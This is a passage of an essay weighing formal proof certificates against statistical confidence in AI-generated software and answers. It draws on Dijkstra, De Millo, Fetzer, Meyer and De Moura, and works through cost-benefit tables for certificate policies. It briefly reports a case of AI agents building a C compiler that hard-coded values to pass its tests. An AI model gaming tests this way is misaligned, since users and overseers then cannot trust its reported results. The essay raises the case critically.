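Meyer also argues that small error rates compound in large programs. He takes the calculation from Edsger Dijkstra, who pointed out in 1970 that if a system has N modules and each has probability p of being correct, the whole system is correct with probability

pᴺ

If p is 99.9%, that comes to 37% for 1,000 modules and less than 1% for 5,000. Garman's estimate for an agent that takes 1,000 steps uses the same arithmetic.

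Meyer notes that the formula assumes modules fail independently. Sepulveda-Jimenez objects that they don't, and cites a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson. In that experiment, programs that different people wrote to the same specification failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict. This is indirect evidence, because Knight and Leveson compared separate versions of one program rather than parts of a single system. But shared faults are plausible when one model writes every module.

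Dependence can change the result completely. Suppose again that there are 1,000 modules and that each is correct 99.9% of the time:

| Where the faults occur | Chance that the whole program is correct |
|---|---|
| Independently in each module | 37% |
| In every module of one program in 1,000, and nowhere else | 99.9% |
| In exactly one module of every program | 0% |

In all three rows, programs have one faulty module on average, so the objection is correct that p alone doesn't determine how reliable the whole program is.

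Meyer's practical conclusion still holds, however. If we know nothing about how faults cluster, we can say only that the chance of at least one fault is no more than N × (1 − p). To guarantee that a program with 1,000 modules is 99% likely to be correct, each module's chance of a fault must be at most 1 in 100,000. Dijkstra's advice that p had better be extremely close to 1 therefore still applies to anyone who wants a guarantee.

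Sepulveda-Jimenez also recommends designing systems so that a fault in one module can't spread. A company can tolerate a mistake in an error message if it can't affect the payroll. De Moura instead emphasises an advantage of proofs. If each module is proved to meet its part of a shared specification, the modules also work together as specified, however many there are.

### Acting on measured error rates

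People often rely on uncertain information, usually with good results, as when a patient takes a pharmacist's advice without proof. Even Tony Hoare, who developed one of the main logics for proving programs correct, accepted that software had become dependable by other means. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) credits careful design reviews, targeted tests and the continual removal of errors from products already in wide use. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, professionally written code had roughly 1 to 10 correctable errors per 1,000 lines, yet software errors explained only 10 of several thousand deaths that people had attributed to dependence on computers.

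This is good evidence that software can be reliable enough for even demanding uses without certificates, at least when people write it and have years to correct it. De Moura doubts that the same methods will keep up with AI. Ammann (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI agents can now produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. Correcting errors after release works only if people find them faster than new ones appear.

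Test results can also overstate reliability. De Moura describes a C compiler that AI agents working in parallel built in two weeks. It could compile large real programs, but he reports that it hard-coded values to satisfy its tests. A high score on those tests would be little evidence of how it handled other code. He argues that a proof can't be satisfied this way because it covers every input, though a proof of a weak specification can also overstate reliability.

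Some statistical guarantees hold for each individual input, so the claim that they cover only averages is also too broad. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) mentions Michael Rabin's test for prime numbers, which accepts a tiny chance of error in exchange for speed. In the test's modern form, each round passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so a composite number would pass 20 rounds in a row less than once in a trillion attempts. This bound applies separately to 8,051 and to every other composite number, because the chance of error comes from the program's random choices and not from which numbers people ask about.

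Language models have no such guarantee, because a model with a fixed misconception about a question can give the same wrong answer in all 20 attempts. The premise therefore holds for the usual statistical methods applied to language models, but not for probabilistic methods in general.

### Whether anyone should believe a proof that nobody reads

De Millo and colleagues are best known for a different objection, that mathematicians don't believe a theorem just because somebody has written down a proof. They come to believe it after colleagues have listened to the argument, referees have read it, and other mathematicians have restated, generalised and used it. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture, which says that four colours are enough for any map, stood for 11 years before another mathematician found a fatal flaw.

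They argue that the formal verification of a program can't go through this process because it is too long and dull for anyone to read, so people would have to accept it "as a pure act of faith". According to the blog Computational Complexity (2021), the article had a large effect on the field, reducing its funding and discouraging students from entering it.

"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) was clearly wrong to predict that verifying any system large and flexible enough for real work would be practically impossible. By 2009, researchers had verified seL4, the 8,700-line core of an operating system. The proof of the four-color theorem is also a problem for the paper's main argument, since mathematicians accepted it even though nobody could check all of its computer calculations by hand.

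The social process continues, but it now concentrates on the kernels, the shared definitions and the final statement. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) recommends this division of labour, in which a person checks the short, readable part of an argument and a formal system checks the long, mechanical part. This answers De Millo and colleagues' objection fairly well for mathematics, but less well for a specification that only one company will ever use.

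James Fetzer objected to verification on philosophical grounds. His *Program verification* (1988) distinguishes algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which cause things to happen in physical machines. We can prove things about an algorithm, but no proof can guarantee how a machine will behave. For example, a memory chip could fail while the machine runs a sorting program that has been proved correct.

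Fetzer is right about this, but a proof can still show that the design has no errors, which leaves engineers to deal with the hardware. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, gives a similar example from security. Proofs about a secure system usually assume that nobody can break the encryption, and someone has to justify that assumption, though not necessarily with another proof.

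Fetzer's objection has even less force against a certificate for a single answer. If a faulty chip makes a computer report the wrong factors of 8,051, multiplying them will reveal the error. The computer that multiplies them could also be faulty, but anyone can repeat the calculation on another machine or on paper.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, raises a more recent worry in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He holds that he doesn't *know* OpenAI's new theorems are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. He follows René Descartes, who resolved to accept nothing he could still doubt.

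Friedman illustrates the method with the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Someone who tries to picture a line that meets it in three will fail, but will understand the claim better for having tried. Lean can reject bad steps in place of the sceptic, but the user doesn't get that understanding from it.

"Authority" is a fair description of how most people use Lean, since they rely on a report that somebody else ran it. But this authority is unusual because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check with a kernel of their choice. De Moura adds that the company supplying the AI shouldn't also control the verification, because that would be a conflict of interest.

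The loss of understanding is a stronger objection, at least in mathematics. *Epistemic Value of Proof* also argues that an informal proof's value doesn't come from the possibility of formalising it. But this is mainly a reason to want an explanation as well as a certificate. A hospital that needs to know whether a pump's software can ever exceed a maximum dose needs a correct answer more than an explanation.

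### Questions with no formal statement

Most questions can't have a certificate, because nobody knows how to state them formally. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, discusses neural networks that tell cats from dogs. They do this very well, but nobody can explain exactly which curves and contrasts in a picture make it a cat. Without such a description, nobody can prove that the network's answer is correct.

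Even when a formal statement is possible, it may be enormous. De Millo and colleagues report that the French national railway's payroll used more than 3,000 pay rates, with separate rates for going uphill and downhill. They also cite an estimate that more than half of the code in a real production system was user interfaces and error messages, which they considered unverifiable.

Advocates expect AI to extend what people can formalise. Max Tegmark conjectures in *Provably Safe AI* that as neural networks become more intelligent, it will be possible to turn a larger fraction of their knowledge into code with proofs. He may be right, but this wouldn't help with a question about someone's birthday, because the answer depends on records. De Moura makes a more practical suggestion for software, in which someone writes a slow program that is obviously correct, the AI writes a fast one, and a proof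 shows that the two always give the same result. The slow program serves as the specification.

Letting the AI write both the program and its specification is risky. Suppose a model misreads a request to sort customers by surname and writes a program that sorts them by first name. If it makes the same mistake in the specification, the proof will succeed. De Millo and colleagues warned in 1979 that checking a program against its specification has value only if the two come from independent sources. Sepulveda-Jimenez considers this the important open question for AI, because models may make the same errors in the specification as in the program.

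Meyer accepts that models can hallucinate specifications, and he wants people to develop the specification and the program together, with AI making suggestions and proof tools checking that the two agree. But agreement isn't enough if both contain the same mistake. In *Questions and answers on AI and verification* (2026), an audience member at his ACM talk asks whether a human wouldn't be better than an agent at settling the requirements. For now a human probably is better, at least for the final decision, since only the people who want the program know what they meant.

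Sepulveda-Jimenez's remaining criticism is of Meyer's claim that hallucination is essential to modern AI. Sepulveda-Jimenez argues that if a system releases only what a verifier accepts, its hallucination rate is zero by construction, relative to the verifier's logic. This is correct, but hardly an objection to Meyer, who recommends combining a model with a verifier. The guarantee also covers only what the verifier's logic checks, so the program that sorts by first name would pass.

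### What certificates cost

Until recently, cost alone ruled out certificates for most software, because it was cheaper to put up with the bugs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that the seL4 proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for every line of code.

AI has greatly reduced the work needed for formal proof. De Moura describes how one mathematician, working with an AI agent, formalised the prime number theorem in three weeks, while an earlier formalisation had taken dozens of people more than a year. Another project used Claude to convert zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean with little human guidance. According to AI Engineer (2026), that project took about a week and produced 32,000 lines of proof.

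The main zlib theorem states that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. It applies only to inputs smaller than one gibibyte, a limit de Moura attributes to how the AI constructed the proof. A program that left its input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem without compressing anything. Ordinary tests therefore remain useful alongside proofs, and the Lean version also had to pass zlib's existing tests.

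The effort needed to produce a proof has fallen much faster than the effort needed to write a specification. Meyer considers formal requirements as hard to develop as programs, and estimates that coding accounts for only 10–20% of the cost of a professional project. Requirements also keep changing, which De Millo and colleagues thought would defeat verification because a small change to a program could mean starting its proof again. An AI can now redo the proof, but someone still has to decide whether the new specification is right.

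### When the requirement is worth its cost

A certificate requirement prevents errors but also blocks true answers that have no certificate. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are false. A right answer is worth 1 point, a false one costs k points, and a withheld one is worth nothing. Certificates exist for 300 of the right answers. If the user accepts everything, the total is

950 − 50k

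If the user requires certificates, the total is 300. The requirement therefore does better when k is greater than 13.

Accepting every answer scores 900 if a false answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and requiring certificates then looks unreasonable. The score falls to −50 if a false answer does 20 times as much harm. If it does between 13 and 19 times as much, accepting everything is worse than requiring certificates but still better than using no answers, as the threshold rule implies for answers that are 95% likely to be right.

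Searching for certificates reduces the benefit of requiring them. If 0.1 points are deducted for each attempt, whether or not it succeeds, 1,000 attempts lose 100 points. The requirement then yields a net 200 points and is worthwhile only if k exceeds 15. At 0.3 points per attempt, the search cancels the entire benefit.

### Certificates where they exist, confidence elsewhere

Users can accept every answer that has a certificate and apply a confidence threshold to the rest, rather than accepting everything or requiring a certificate every time.

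In the example, 700 answers have no certificate, and 650 of them are right. Suppose a confidence score divides them into two groups. The high-confidence group has 500 answers, of which 5 are false, and the low-confidence group has 200, of which 45 are false. A mixed policy accepts the 300 certified answers and the high-confidence group, for a total of

300 + 495 − 5k = 795 − 5k

| Cost of a false answer, k | Accept everything | Require certificates | Mixed policy |
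|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 300 | 790 |
| 10 | 450 | 300 | 745 |
| 20 | −50 | 300 | 695 |
| 200 | −9,050 | 300 | −205 |

The mixed policy is the best of the three when k is between about 3.4 and 99, a range that includes many ordinary uses. A strict requirement makes sense only when a false answer is at least roughly 100 times as bad as a right answer is good. These figures depend on how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. If it didn't separate them at all, the mixed policy would have no advantage.

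Certificates may contribute less to the mixed policy than the table suggests. If the 300 certified answers would all have passed the confidence threshold, the same threshold without certificates would also score 795 − 5k. Certificates would then matter only at very high stakes, where the user would not accept answers on confidence alone. They help more at moderate stakes if the model is often unsure of answers that have proofs.

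The calculation also assumes that every certificate proves the statement the user meant. Suppose instead that 3 of the 300 certified answers are false because of translation mistakes. Certified answers are then wrong 1% of the time, as often as the high-confidence group, and no longer deserve special treatment. A certificate is better evidence than high confidence only if these mistakes are rarer than errors among high-confidence answers.

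The threshold for uncertified answers needs to be justified with labelled cases, and conformal methods can do this under their usual assumptions. Sepulveda-Jimenez proposes a framework that combines conformal guarantees with verification. The threshold should vary with the use. A programmer might accept an uncertified suggestion for the colour of a button but require a proof for the code that checks passwords.

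### What a "verified" label does to readers

A "verified" label could make people careless. De Millo and colleagues imagine a programmer who sees this label and knows that the program meets its specification, but not whether it is safe or what happens when it exceeds its limits. They describe a "Titanic effect", in which people remove safeguards from a system because they believe it can't fail, which makes any failure much worse.

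De Millo and colleagues cite a real example, Euclid, a programming language designed for verification. Its designers made no special provision for handling errors while a program was running, because "runtime software errors should not occur in verified programs". This shows that belief in proof can lead experts to leave out a safeguard, although the paper reports no resulting disaster.

More recent evidence comes from people who use AI to write code. De Moura quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy: "I 'Accept All' always, I don't read the diffs anymore" (diffs are lists of changes to the code). Karpathy later outlined a more cautious method for code he cared about. In an experiment by Meyer and his colleagues, programmers tried to fix faulty programs with help from a language model. Some followed credible but wrong advice through several rounds of changes before giving up. If people rely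 on AI this much without a certificate, they would probably check even less with one.

Formal verification can hide mistakes too. Researchers in Singapore who verified Rabia, a method for keeping several computers in agreement, found an inconsistency in an earlier formal verification that two separate tools had missed. Together, these cases make the concern reasonable, though none of them measures how much a label itself changes readers' behaviour.

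Carelessness about answers that really have been proved does little harm. The greater danger is that readers also become careless about the others. Suppose a reader normally catches 60% of the 50 false answers in the example and misses 20. If seeing 300 correct labels makes the reader less careful with everything else, and the share caught falls to 40%, the reader misses 30, even though every label was accurate.

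A more specific label would help. For zlib, it could state that Lean has checked that decompression restores any input smaller than one gibibyte. A user with a larger file would then know that the proof doesn't cover it, and a developer would have a reason to keep the error-handling code.
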